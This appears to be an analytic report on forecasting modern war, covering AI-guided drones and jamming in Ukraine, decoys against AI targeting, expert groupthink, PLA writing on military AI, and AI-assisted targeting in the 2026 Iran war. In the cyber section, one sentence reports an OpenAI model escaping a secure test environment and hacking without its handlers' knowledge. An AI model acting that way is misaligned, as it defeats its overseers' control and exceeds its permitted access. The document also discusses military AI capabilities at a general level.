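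The casualty figures for the autumn are even less certain. Cole (2026) reports in *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* that Ukraine's General Staff counted 54,400 Russians killed or seriously wounded in October, and Saillofest gives more than 68,000 killed or wounded for November. These numbers are far above CSIS's monthly estimate for the first half of the year. Russian losses probably rose during the autumn attack, but Ukraine has an interest in reporting high figures. In *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, an analyst writing as Jomini of the West (2026) estimates an 80 to 95 percent chance that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has run out of strength.

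### Drones, jamming, fibre and AI

The contest between drones and jamming has gone through several cycles of adaptation. It began with small first-person-view drones, which carry explosives. A pilot wearing goggles that show the drone's camera view flies it into the target. Ukrainian units used these drones successfully in late 2022 and early 2023. Kofman writes that Russia used only a few in early summer 2023, but by the autumn the drones were among the main reasons troops could hardly move by day within 5 to 10 kilometres of the front.

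These drones depend on a radio link to the pilot, and Russian units became good at jamming it by detecting an approaching drone's frequency and tuning their jammers to match. Drones also interfered with one another, which made it hard to fly many in the same place. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute reported that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's cheap first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the pilot and the part of the front. Yet they also found that drones accounted for about two-thirds of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed.

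Russia got around jamming by replacing the drone's radio link with a cable. In the spring of 2024 Ukrainian soldiers found a Russian drone that unrolled a thin optical fibre behind it as it flew. Jammers can't affect a signal inside a fibre, and the picture stays clear until impact. By early 2025 Russian crews were using such drones to attack the supply road into the part of Russia's Kursk region that Ukraine had occupied, which helped force the Ukrainians out. But the cable limits the drone's range, adds weight and can snag on trees. Armies responded by putting nets over the roads and attacking the drone crews.

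Ukrainian developers also worked on getting around jamming by letting an image model steer the drone over the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that such software raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. An increase from 15 to 75 percent would cut the average number of drones needed per hit from between six and seven to fewer than two. Watling and Reynolds's account implies a higher starting rate, with 20 to 40 percent of drones reaching their targets. Measured against that rate, the improvement would still be roughly two- to fourfold.

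The enemy can counter this too, by jamming the link before the pilot has picked a target or by fooling the software with a decoy. The next generation of drones is designed to deal with both. CSIS describes the Hornet, an attack drone with a range of up to 150 kilometres that costs about $6,000. Its software finds targets in live video by day or night without a satellite connection. It also checks an object's shape, surface texture and heat for signs that it is a decoy, so a good decoy now has to give off heat as well as look right.

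CSIS estimates that Russia lost nearly eight soldiers for every one Ukraine lost in the first half of 2026, compared with two or three for most of the war, and attributes much of the change to Ukraine's drones, including those that use AI. That would be a very large effect, but it is hard to separate from other causes. Early in 2026 SpaceX restricted Russian access to its Starlink satellite internet service, which damaged Russian command just as the new drones were arriving. Russian commanders also adopted tactics that lost more soldiers, sending small groups on foot through areas monitored by drones.

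The Excalibur shell lost nearly all of its value to jamming, but drones have become more important with each cycle. The zone in which they make movement extremely dangerous has grown from 5–10 kilometres in 2023 to about 20–40 in 2026. Forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that every advantage will disappear, but they also shouldn't assume that drones would do as well in a war of rapid movement. Kofman points out that both armies were already struggling to attack in large groups before these drones spread, and that small groups on a static front are much easier for a drone crew to catch.

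### Inventing a counter and spreading it

A counter used by only one brigade has little effect on a front of more than 1,000 kilometres. According to Kofman, Ukraine was usually better at inventing. It had many small companies, and some of its best drone units were started by entrepreneurs and staffed by volunteers who built their own equipment. But their solutions often reached only parts of the army. Russia copied what worked and, once its centralised defence industry had chosen a design, could produce it in large numbers. The best example is the Lancet attack drone. Russia began the war with few Lancets, but by mid-2023 they had become the main threat to Ukrainian artillery. Russia didn't keep this advantage in every kind of drone, and by 2024 Ukraine had roughly caught up in producing first-person-view drones.

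New weapons can spread slowly even when their design is no secret. Ukrainians could examine a captured fibre-optic drone in the spring of 2024, but Ukraine did not field such drones in large numbers until 2025. AI guidance has also spread slowly. In 2025 the Pentagon paid the company Auterion to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, enough for less than 1 percent of the about 4.5 million first-person-view drones Ukraine planned to buy that year. Other companies also supplied such software, but a forecaster who had seen videos of a few successful strikes could easily have overestimated how common it was.

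A shortage of trained people often limits how quickly an army can adapt. A team that flies attack drones may need a pilot, a co-pilot, a technician and a weapons specialist. Kofman suspects that training limits how many drone units Russia can form more than the supply of drones does. Russia gave its convict assault companies only ten to fifteen days of training, enough to fill a unit but not to teach it a new way of fighting.

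An army also has to find out what is going wrong. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the Russian military studies past wars more systematically than most Western forces do but punishes officers who report failure. Russian units have still learned a lot about tactics. The institute thinks punishing such officers will do more harm after the war, when those who kept quiet will help decide which lessons the army draws.

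### Finding and hiding

Another contest in the RAND report by Burdette and colleagues is between hiding forces and finding them. They expect hiding to remain possible, and think AI might even make it easier, despite AI's speed at searching sensor data.

It imagines "fog of war machines", software that plans deception. ScienceBlog says they would direct groups of decoys, send false radio traffic, move troops when no satellite was overhead, and sometimes reveal real units on purpose to confuse the enemy further. Successful deceptions in past wars often depended on a few talented amateurs, but software could make deception routine.

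Decoys can defeat even good sensors. Suppose an army hides 100 missile launchers among 900 decoys. The enemy's software correctly flags 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 10 percent of the decoys, so its target list has 95 launchers and 90 decoys. With 200 missiles that always hit, the enemy can destroy everything on the list. Now suppose the army builds better decoys, and the software still flags 95 percent of the launchers but also flags half the decoys. The list then has 95 launchers and 450 decoys, and 200 missiles fired at random targets on it will destroy about 35 launchers. If the software flags decoys as often as launchers, the missiles will destroy about 20. As long as a decoy costs much less than the missile that destroys it, the hiding side can usually afford to build more.

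More computing power does not help in the last case, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows why:

odds that it is real after the picture = odds before × (chance of this picture from a launcher ÷ chance of this picture from a decoy)

Before the picture is taken, the odds are 100 to 900, or one to nine. If launchers and decoys look identical to every available sensor, the fraction in brackets equals one, and the odds stay at one to nine however long a computer analyzes the picture. Telling them apart requires information from another source, such as a heat sensor or a drone that stays in the area to record whether a fuel truck arrives.

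The report also makes an argument from computer science. Combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, and nobody knows a method that quickly solves every large case of an NP-hard problem. This argument is weaker because it concerns the hardest cases, and programs often find good approximate answers to ordinary ones. A skilled deceiver would try to create hard cases but might not succeed.

Geist and Blumenthal had already argued in *Military Deception* (2019) that technologies of misdirection were winning. Edward Geist is also one of the RAND report's seven authors, so the two works are not independent evidence. Ukraine gives some support to both sides. The Russian positions of 2023 deceived planners who had excellent satellite pictures, and Ukrainian gunners have used realistic decoys to draw Lancets away from their guns. But few soldiers can now cross the open ground near the front unseen.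 It seems easier to hide something that stays still than something that has to move, which is another reason drones have helped defenders.

### Headquarters and the front

The RAND report predicts that AI will favour mission command, in which senior officers set the goal and local commanders decide how to reach it. AI could also let a general staff direct every unit from one place, or let machines at the front decide for themselves, but the report expects neither. The reason is again that people at different levels of command have different information. A lieutenant knows that a bridge has just collapsed, and headquarters knows that another division is about to attack. AI can help both of them think faster, but neither can use what only the other knows unless the message gets through.

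Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, likewise base their argument on this difference in knowledge. They want AI to condense reports going up the chain of command and turn them into short, usable guidance going back down. This would make central control more practical while the network is working, but jamming makes it risky to assume that it will be. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that large central staffs are also vulnerable to Chinese cyberattacks and long-range missiles.

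Neither arrangement can correct false reports. If Russian officers tell headquarters that they hold a village they have not taken, an AI system that relies on their reports will make bad plans faster. Drone video and satellite pictures could expose some of these lies if commanders want to know the truth.

### Cyber offence and defence

An attacker needs to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while a defender has to protect every line. The RAND report suggests that AI could reduce the attacker's advantage by finding flaws before anyone installs the software. It also warns that the AI systems become targets, since an attacker who takes over the AI defending a network may gain access to everything it protects.

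Other researchers disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. *Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, argues that defence has more to gain from automation because attacks depend on creative deception. CNAS (2025) describes how AI could help attackers. States have to prepare cyber operations long in advance, and they are often limited by how fast people can work. AI that could run a whole operation would remove that limit, though CNAS thought AI was only beginning to develop this ability. *AI in Cyber Conflict*, an article from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, recounts how an OpenAI model escaped from a supposedly secure test environment in 2026 and carried out a hack without its handlers' knowledge. The article still predicts that defence will benefit more in the long run, after a period in which attackers have opportunities.

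The timing of software repairs could matter more to a war forecast than whether AI favours attackers or defenders in the long run. AI may write a repair for a flaw within minutes, but someone must still install it on warships, in power stations and on old computers that can't stop running. Until then attackers can use the flaw, and the repair itself may show them where to look. A country that updates its software slowly could therefore be worse off because of AI progress that eventually helps defenders. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reasonably considers each of the usual arguments for an offensive or defensive advantage separately, examining how different levels of AI would change it.

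### Could AI adapt faster than any human opponent?

A side with much better AI might notice a new enemy tactic within hours, devise a counter overnight and change its methods again before the enemy had responded. *Agentic Warfare* gives this some support, arguing that AI is already cutting the time some staff decisions take from days to minutes.

How much AI would help an army adapt depends on which part of the cycle is slow. Suppose an army takes 10 days to understand a new weapon, 30 to design a counter, 60 to produce it, and 20 to deliver it and train the troops, for a total of 120 days. AI that designs ten times as fast would cut the total by less than a quarter, to 93 days. If the counter is a software update that takes two days to send out, the same AI would cut the total from 42 days to 15. A lead in AI should therefore matter most for jamming, image recognition and cyber operations,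 and much less for mines, shells and armour. AI could also speed up factories and training, but it would have to do so while the enemy was attacking the factories.

If AI speeds up both sides' adaptation in the same proportion, neither gains a relative advantage. Suppose one army introduces a useful new weapon every 120 days and its enemy needs 90 days to counter each one. The first army then has an advantage 75 percent of the time. If AI halves both numbers, to 60 days and 45, the share is still 75 percent. If AI halves only the enemy's time, the share falls to 37.5 percent. Both sides are likely to improve about equally when they have similar AI, factories and access to parts. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both buy many of their drone components from China. A lead in AI models may also be short.

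Even if both sides adapt faster by the same amount, the war could change, because shorter advantages are harder to use. If an army needs 60 days to prepare a major attack, a 90-day advantage leaves it 30 days to exploit, while a 45-day advantage ends before the attack begins. The side that is content with a stalemate may therefore benefit most.

More worryingly, AI could work out the enemy's likely responses in advance, letting an army stockpile its next three counters before it needed them. The army would still have to guess which ones to produce, and the enemy would try to mislead it. But an army that had the resources to act on several guesses might stay ahead for a long time, and no past war rules this out.

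Researchers could look for early signs of such a lead in Ukraine. For each new weapon, they would record when one side first used it, when the other side first countered it, and when half of that other side's front-line units had the counter. If better AI shortened only the time to the first working counter, production and training would still limit how fast an army could adapt. If the side with better AI also equipped half its units much sooner than its opponent did, forecasts based on the slower cycles of past wars would need revising.

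## Mirror imaging and agreement among experts

To predict how an army will fight or adapt, an analyst has to know how its commanders think, and evidence about that is usually scarce. In early 2022 anyone with satellite pictures could count the Russian aircraft near Ukraine, but few people outside Moscow knew what orders the pilots would get. Western analysts knew in detail how the US Air Force would use an advantage in aircraft, and they could easily fill the gap with that knowledge. Mirror imaging often enters an estimate this way, and the analyst may not notice it because the aircraft and targets are real and only the plan comes from another air force.

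Analysts can also project their own side's goals onto an adversary. French intelligence did this when it reasoned that an invasion would damage Russia too much for Putin to order it. Rutland admits in The National Interest that he, like many analysts, found it too hard to imagine Putin starting a devastating land war.

### An American plan for a Russian invasion

In his foreword to Cohen and O'Brien's study, Strachan gives several examples of analysts applying other armies' doctrine and experience to Russia and Ukraine. Before the invasion, many analysts predicted that Russia would open with "shock and awe", an American term for stunning an enemy with overwhelming force, mostly from the air. It is best known from the American attack on Iraq in 2003. A NATO army would be unlikely to go to war without strong air support, so Ukraine's shortage of aircraft looked fatal.

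Russia did open with missile and air strikes, but they achieved much less than analysts had expected. Williams writes in *Putin's Missile War* that Russia underestimated how large a missile campaign it would need, and that Ukraine had prepared well in the days before the invasion. Ukraine's air defences survived. Strachan notes that they protected the major cities strikingly well, and that fewer civilians died than forecasters had feared.

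Analysts also expected cyberattacks to paralyse Ukraine's government and army, and some wrote as though cyberwarfare might replace conventional fighting. A Russian cyberattack in the early hours of 24 February did disable thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's military used. But Ukraine's defences coped, and both sides have since used cyber operations mainly to support other kinds of fighting. Strachan counts this expectation as mirror imaging too. That explanation is weaker here, because Russian hackers had already caused power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. Analysts therefore had some evidence of Russia's abilities, though they seem to have exaggerated it. Renz quotes two researchers who warned shortly before the invasion that predictions of "impending cyber doom" overstated those abilities and distracted from the military threat.

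Russia did not have the kind of superiority over Ukraine that the United States had over Iraq, which weakens The Economist's comparison with Baghdad. American forces took that city about three weeks after they invaded. Cohen and O'Brien point out that sanctions and isolation had weakened Iraq so much that it could offer only sporadic resistance. The United States could also coordinate intense air attacks day after day, and its army outclassed Iraq's in technology, training and organisation. The comparison had some basis, because Kyiv is less than 65 miles from Belarus and the Russians had a much shorter drive.

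Many analysts extended the analogy beyond the fall of the capital, expecting a quick conventional Russian victory and then an insurgency, as the United States had experienced in Afghanistan and Iraq. They did not account for Ukraine using conventional and guerrilla warfare at the same time, which it had been preparing to do since 2014. While the regular army fought the main Russian columns, small territorial defence units and sabotage teams were ready to attack the roads behind them.

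Strachan goes a little too far when he treats the expected air campaign as purely American doctrine. One analyst whom Cohen and O'Brien quote based that expectation on Russian military writing about the "Initial Period of War", which describes short, intense strikes meant to make a government surrender before most ground forces have entered the fight. The analyst wrongly trusted that the Russian military could do what its own theorists described.

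### Taking an adversary at its word

In peacetime, analysts have to rely on an army's doctrine, exercises and recent wars for much of their evidence, but the army chooses much of what outsiders see. In September 2021 Russia held Zapad, a large exercise with Belarus, and one analyst wrote that it was "not just military theater" but confirmed years of reform. The exercise did show that Russia could move large forces quickly, but it could not show how those forces would cope with an enemy whose actions weren't scripted.

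Russia's air war in Syria was a poor guide to how its air force would perform over Ukraine. Russian aircraft flew an average of 70 to 80 missions a day in Syria. According to a RAND commentary from January 2022, 92 percent of Russia's air force pilots had recent combat experience there, but they had little experience of flying through hostile air defences, which they would have to do over Ukraine. Analysts were right about the pilots' experience but gave it too much weight when forecasting a different kind of war.

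Cohen and O'Brien write that specialists on the Russian military often tacitly accepted Moscow's view that Ukrainian nationhood was not quite real. Ten days before the invasion, a guest on a think-tank podcast said it was hard to tell whether Ukrainians would rise up or some would decide that Russian rule was "not a big change".

The so-called Gerasimov doctrine shows how confused mirror imaging can become. In 2013 General Valery Gerasimov, the head of Russia's general staff, published an article about the mix of political, economic and military methods that he mistakenly believed Western countries were using to topple governments. After Russia seized Crimea the next year, many Western readers took the article to describe Russia's own secret method. Mark Galeotti, who had coined the phrase "Gerasimov doctrine" for a blog post, later apologised for it.

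Mirror imaging and excessive trust in an adversary's claims can reinforce each other. Suppose an analyst reads in Russian doctrine that Russia plans to destroy an enemy's air defences in the first hours of a war. The doctrine gives little information about whether Russian staffs can find moving launchers, coordinate hundreds of aircraft and check which targets they have hit. If the analyst fills that gap with what a good Western air force can do, the estimate combines Russian ambitions with Western skill. It then describes a military that doesn't exist, even though both parts of the estimate come from respectable sources.

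A related assumption is that the enemy will at least plan sensibly. In *Strange Debacle* (2022), Christopher Dougherty, a former Pentagon adviser who designs war games, defends the analysts on this point. He writes that war games and computer models are designed around competent opponents. He recalls that Dara Massicot, a specialist on the Russian military, said during a war game several years earlier that poor logistics and command would limit Russia in complex operations. Analysts knew of these weaknesses but expected Russia to know of them too and to choose a smaller war. Instead, Russia attacked on several fronts, often sending small units forward alone when its doctrine called for battalion groups with their own artillery and air defence.

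A government choosing an aircraft that it will fly for forty years can reasonably assume a competent enemy, but a forecast of a war's outcome has to allow for bad plans. Dougherty recommends studying political leaders and their armed forces together, because in his experience at the Pentagon separate groups of analysts studied each. An analyst who knew how little bad news reached Putin might have taken the possibility of a bad plan more seriously.

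### When experts agree

Experts who rely on the same few reports add little by agreeing, and a standard formula from statistics shows how little. Suppose that n analysts each estimate how many weeks a city will hold out, that they are equally accurate, and that r is the correlation between any two analysts' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging their estimates is then only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

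n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, 20 analysts are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and 200 are equivalent to slightly fewer than 2. Nobody has measured the correlation among Russia specialists, but the formula shows why adding more experts from the same circle helps little.

Analysts can come to make the same errors without anyone intending it. For example, one analyst might write that an exercise proves Russia's readiness, and a second might cite the first. Both brief an official, a newspaper quotes the official, and a third analyst cites the newspaper. A reader then finds several sources for a claim that rests on one exercise. Cohen and O'Brien say that the 10 to 20 leading specialists constantly cited one another with approval and treated outsiders with some disdain. Most had degrees in political science and had spent their careers in think tanks, and few had been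 soldiers. Their field had shrunk after the Cold War, so a young analyst often needed the support of its leading figures to get ahead.

They also shared a scenario, because Western war games about Russia before 2022 dealt mostly with an attack on the Baltic states. In RAND's version, about 27 Russian battalions with heavy weapons faced 12 lighter NATO ones, and Russian troops reached the capitals within 36 to 60 hours. Dougherty and Renz both think this focus was a problem, because analysts learned about Russian power in one kind of war and then had to judge a very different one. Ukraine is several times the size of the three Baltic states together and had a much larger army than any of them.

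Funding may have biased the forecasts in the same direction. The US Department of Defense paid for much of the research, and Cohen and O'Brien argue that this discouraged analysts from rating Russia low. They also see signs of groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the tendency of people in a close group to suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. Janis's signs include "mindguards", members who shield the group from dissent, and stereotyped views of outsiders.

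Groupthink is easy to misdiagnose after a failure, because a group that agrees because it has good evidence can look much the same. It also can't fully explain the experts' confidence, since experts who disagreed with each other were confident too. In January 2023 Foreign Affairs asked 73 experts whether Ukraine would eventually have to give up territory. Their answers varied widely, but 44 put their confidence at seven out of ten or higher, Rutland reports in The National Interest. Rutland suspects that the media encourage this confidence, because journalists return to the same people, who show their authority by sounding certain.

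Renz blames policy-makers and pundits more than specialists for the inflated picture of Russia, and points to the reaction to the seizure of Crimea. NATO's top commander called the operation "the most amazing information warfare blitzkrieg we have ever seen", and officials began to worry about Russian "hybrid warfare". Many specialists objected that the methods were not new and that the concept did not come from Russian thinking. Andrew Monaghan, a British specialist, complained that debunking the concept took time that specialists could have spent developing a better account of the Russian military. Renz also describes a double standard at NATO. When the alliance advised Ukraine on military reform, it insisted that leadership and fighting corruption mattered more than equipment, but Western officials did not apply the same standard to Russia's forces.

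Renz's explanation is easier to reconcile with Cohen and O'Brien's than either side suggests. If officials prefer alarming assessments, the analysts who write them will give more briefings, be quoted more often and win more grants. After ten years the most prominent specialists may largely agree even if none of them has changed their mind or suppressed a doubt. The cautious work that Renz cites would still exist, but few officials would have read it. This kind of selection would also explain why the consensus survived criticism from inside the field.

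### Chinese military writing about AI

The same problems affect Western estimates of how China would use AI in war. The Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describes its modernisation in three steps: acquiring modern weapons, connecting them with information technology, and using AI to manage the information and automate some of the weapons. It calls the last step "intelligentization". *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) shows that a 2020 strategy textbook from China's National Defense University already treated intelligentized warfare as the main form of future war.

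*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, reviews more than 100 Chinese articles from January 2024 to July 2025. Most of the research concerned weapons and "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Chinese authors want AI to combine data from different services, coordinate groups of drones and help commanders decide faster. Many also write about logistics, and local units already report using AI to manage warehouses. One professor described the aim as "creat[ing] a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries".

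The Chinese authors also acknowledge a lack of real combat data, especially on underwater operations and complex air battles. They worry that enemies will feed false signals to their AI, that the software may contain hidden backdoors, and that officers will stop considering options the system doesn't show them. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found a similar mixture of high hopes and admitted risks in more than 370 articles from the PLA's official newspaper, PLA Daily.

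One of the admitted weaknesses could make Chinese use of AI quite different from American use. The PLA has long complained of "five incapables", meaning that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make their own decisions, deploy their forces or handle surprises. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA may use advanced AI to make up for these shortcomings. An American analyst who expects AI to give capable junior officers more freedom could misread a Chinese system built to compensate for weak ones.

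American assumptions about China's goals may be even less accurate. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI roughly as capable as people at most tasks. The recommendation makes most sense if China is also racing for AGI. But the Chinese government's AI plan of August 2025 emphasises adoption over building the most advanced models, and sets targets for AI use of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

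The introduction to an English translation of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) reviews the dispute over whether the Chinese state is pursuing AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge found little evidence of a state-led project, though he acknowledged he could not see into the defence sector. RAND's Kyle Chan reached a similar view in February 2026. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, had argued, however, that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy. Much of Johnson's evidence depends on a Chinese term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and a reader who expects a race will tend to choose the first meaning. Some Chinese companies clearly want AGI. The founder of DeepSeek has called it "our destination", but in January 2026 a leading researcher at Alibaba said American laboratories had ten to a hundred times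 as much computing power.

Some people in the PLA do think about AGI, and it would be equally wrong to conclude otherwise from policy documents. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng teach at the National Defense University, and Hu designed the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. In a January 2025 article in PLA Daily, they argued that AGI would be far more disruptive than present AI because it would speed up science itself. They also feared that it would give an advantage to whoever struck first and that people might lose control of it. Wang and colleagues found little Chinese military writing on such dangers, although they searched PLA Daily for the same months. One article is consistent with that finding, and it seems to have had no visible follow-up, but it shows how easily a review can give the impression that a military has not considered something.

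If China's military mainly wants to spread useful AI through its forces, comparing each country's best model is a poor way to compare their armies. The United States could still have the best model while Chinese units became better at using ordinary AI for supply and targeting.

### How far to trust it

Chinese military publications may mislead foreign readers, intentionally or not. Official news articles serve as propaganda and may leave out embarrassing weaknesses. The most sensitive debates may appear only in classified journals, so a danger that open publications don't mention may still be under discussion. Even admissions of weakness can be self-serving. For example, an instructor at a military college who says that officers need more AI training is also making a case for the college.

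Wang and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits, and they could read only summaries of some articles. But their argument that the sample is representative is partly circular. They found the journals by following leads from one to the next, then were reassured when the articles matched the PLA's publicly stated aims. The articles would also match those aims if their writers were repeating the official line. Agreement among the Russia specialists raised the same problem, but here the shared source is the Chinese Communist Party.

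Purchases are a useful check because they show what units will pay for. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for technology used in command, intelligence and targeting. Recorded Future judges in *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA has probably bought generative AI for intelligence work, and that the PLA and Chinese defence companies have very likely adapted foreign and Chinese language models for this work. These sources support the view that the PLA's interest is serious, but they don't show that the systems work, and secret purchases won't appear among public requests.

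There is less evidence of working systems. Wang and colleagues found reports of units using AI in logistics and training, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up decisions or coordinate drones. In September 2025 China displayed "unmanned intelligent" forces at a military parade. Analysts should be at least as careful with a parade as they should have been with the Zapad exercises, which at least had a scripted enemy.

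### Would AI analysts repeat the consensus?

Intelligence agencies increasingly use AI to read and summarise what people have written, so its judgements may repeat those people's mistakes. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) argues that systems trained on the past will tend to predict that the past will continue. Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, compares this to the CIA's mistake before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American spy planes had not flown over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, analysts reasoned that because the Soviet Union had never placed offensive missiles in such a location before, it had not done so in Cuba. Brenner adds that if competing AI systems did come to agree, a surprise would become more likely.

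Brenner doesn't test his argument, but some experiments support part of it. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The questions were not about war, so the figure can't be applied to military estimates. But it suggests that asking five models for a forecast is much less informative than asking five independent experts, and asking one model a thousand times is even less informative.

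A model's advice can also depend on which country is acting. In another 2025 study, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at CSIS gave seven models hundreds of foreign-policy scenarios and varied the country making the decision. The models often recommended less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. A model with that tendency would be a poor stand-in for Beijing in a war game. Newer models have since replaced these, so the size of the effect may have changed, but the same method could still be used to test for it.

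AI could also help forecasters avoid some of the mistakes they made in 2022. Few Russia specialists could read Ukrainian, and hardly anyone had time to go through local polls, trainers' reports and court records about stolen army supplies. A language model can read all of these. Its forecast would depend on whether users asked it to weigh that evidence or to summarise expert opinion, since a faithful summary in January 2022 would have predicted that Kyiv would fall.

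If rival governments used similar models, their analysts might make similar mistakes. Rong and Hu cite the historian Geoffrey Blainey's argument that wars begin when states misjudge each other's strength or will, so similar estimates could prevent some wars. But they doubt that AGI would end wars caused by misjudgment, partly because accurate intelligence can also make leaders overconfident. The country under attack would also have to share the estimates. In February 2022, Washington and Moscow both expected Kyiv to fall within days, but Ukraine's army did not.

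## The 2026 war on Iran: AI-assisted strikes and their results

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military used AI to help choose its targets from the first day, and Iran's air force and navy could not match the attackers'. The war should have been short if finding and striking targets faster were enough to win it.

### What forecasters expected

Earlier that month the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the US intelligence agencies, had concluded that neither limited strikes nor a long campaign was likely to bring a new government to power in Iran, even if the attack killed its leaders. According to two people who described the classified report in Navy Times (2026), the council saw no powerful or united opposition that could take over. It expected Iran's establishment to stay in power if the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died.

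President Trump was much more optimistic. On 23 February he wrote that General Dan Caine, the most senior US military officer, thought a war with Iran would be "something easily won". *Trump denies top US officer warned of Iran strike risks* (Kemp and Dunlop, 2026) contrasts this with American press reports that Caine had warned of a long entanglement, munition shortages and a lack of allied support. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a general can be confident of winning the battles and still doubt that the war will end soon.

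Max Boot of the Council on Foreign Relations gave the clearest public forecast of a long war in *Trump Should Take the U.S. Military's Warning on Iran Seriously* (2026), published four days before the attack. He warned that Iran might absorb the bombing without giving in. His "ultimate nightmare" was that it would close the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about 20 percent of the oil the world consumes. Iran had left the strait open during a 12-day war in June 2025, but Boot thought it might act differently if its leaders believed Trump wanted to overthrow them.

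Some pessimists were also wrong about how long weapons would last. Boot cited a report that Israeli intelligence expected US forces in the region to run short of weapons after four or five days of intense strikes, but the main campaign lasted 38 days. The estimate covered only the forces already there, and Washington could bring in weapons from elsewhere. In *Constraints in the US-Israel War With Iran* (2026), the Polish research institute PISM said on 3 March that all three countries could exhaust their arsenals within two to three months, but Iran was still launching missiles in July. Trump made the opposite error when he wrote on 2 March that the United States had a "virtually unlimited supply" of certain munitions (Sherman, 2026). Some American stocks later became "dangerously low", according to a source in Ynet's *Trump's top general seeks Iran war 'off-ramp' as US military options narrow*.

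Forecasts of the war's length are harder to judge. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) says Trump expected a four-to-six-week operation from the beginning, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on 2 March that there was no timeline. Later that month Byron Callan, a Wall Street analyst, gave a 25 percent chance that the war would be over by the end of May, 45 percent that it would be settled in the autumn and 35 percent that it would last into 2027. These figures, which Fortune (2026) reported, add up to 105 percent, so either the periods overlap or at least one figure is too high. Callan's forecast is still easier to check than most because it has dates and probabilities, but scoring it would require deciding whether a ceasefire that both sides keep breaking counts as the end of a war.

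Investors at first expected little disruption. On 4 March RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, noted that the main US stock index had barely moved, and tied the war's length to American political resolve. According to Arab News' *How long can Iran's regime fight on?* (2026), when the war began, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave Iran's government a 59 percent chance of surviving, and in early June they gave it 99 percent. The bettors had initially taken collapse more seriously than the intelligence council had.

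For decades the US military had regarded closure of the strait as the main risk of a war with Iran, so it should have surprised nobody. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) reports that, according to two officials familiar with the planning, the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to close it. Most US intelligence agencies had shared the mistaken forecast about Ukraine in 2022, but in 2026 the intelligence council and, by most press accounts, the top general raised the right doubts beforehand, and the president went ahead anyway. Better analysis would not have helped much unless he had given it more weight.

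### How Maven chose targets

The US military's main AI tool in the war was the Maven Smart System, software built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of a Pentagon project, begun in 2017, to analyse drone video that no one had time to watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describe how it works:

1. Maven puts satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other intelligence on a single map. In 2024 the version used by Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.
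2. Image-recognition models look for possible targets and mark each with a yellow box. Analysts check the labels.
3. Commanders ask for lists of a certain kind of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and the system ranks them by importance.
4. For each target, the software compares the available aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. It then proposes a strike package, including the route and the munitions.
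5. After an officer has ordered the strike, the system reviews the damage reports and produces a new target list within minutes.

Staff had previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

Maven also included Claude, a large language model from Anthropic. Such a model lets analysts ask questions in ordinary language and can look for patterns among thousands of detections. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, with precise coordinates and an order of priority. The Pentagon had banned Claude the week before, after a dispute over how the military could use it, but kept using it in Iran because it had no replacement ready.

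### More than 13,000 targets

Hegseth and Caine told reporters that US forces had struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the total at more than 13,000 by 6 April. Both figures come from the US military and count the targets it struck, whether or not AI had suggested them. They exclude Israel's separate strikes.

It is hard to tell how many of these strikes AI made possible. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, but RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, cites experts who put it at roughly twice the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003. These figures conflict if both refer to the number of targets hit. The larger one may describe how fast a staff can process targets, but the supply of aircraft, crews and bombs also limits a bombing campaign.

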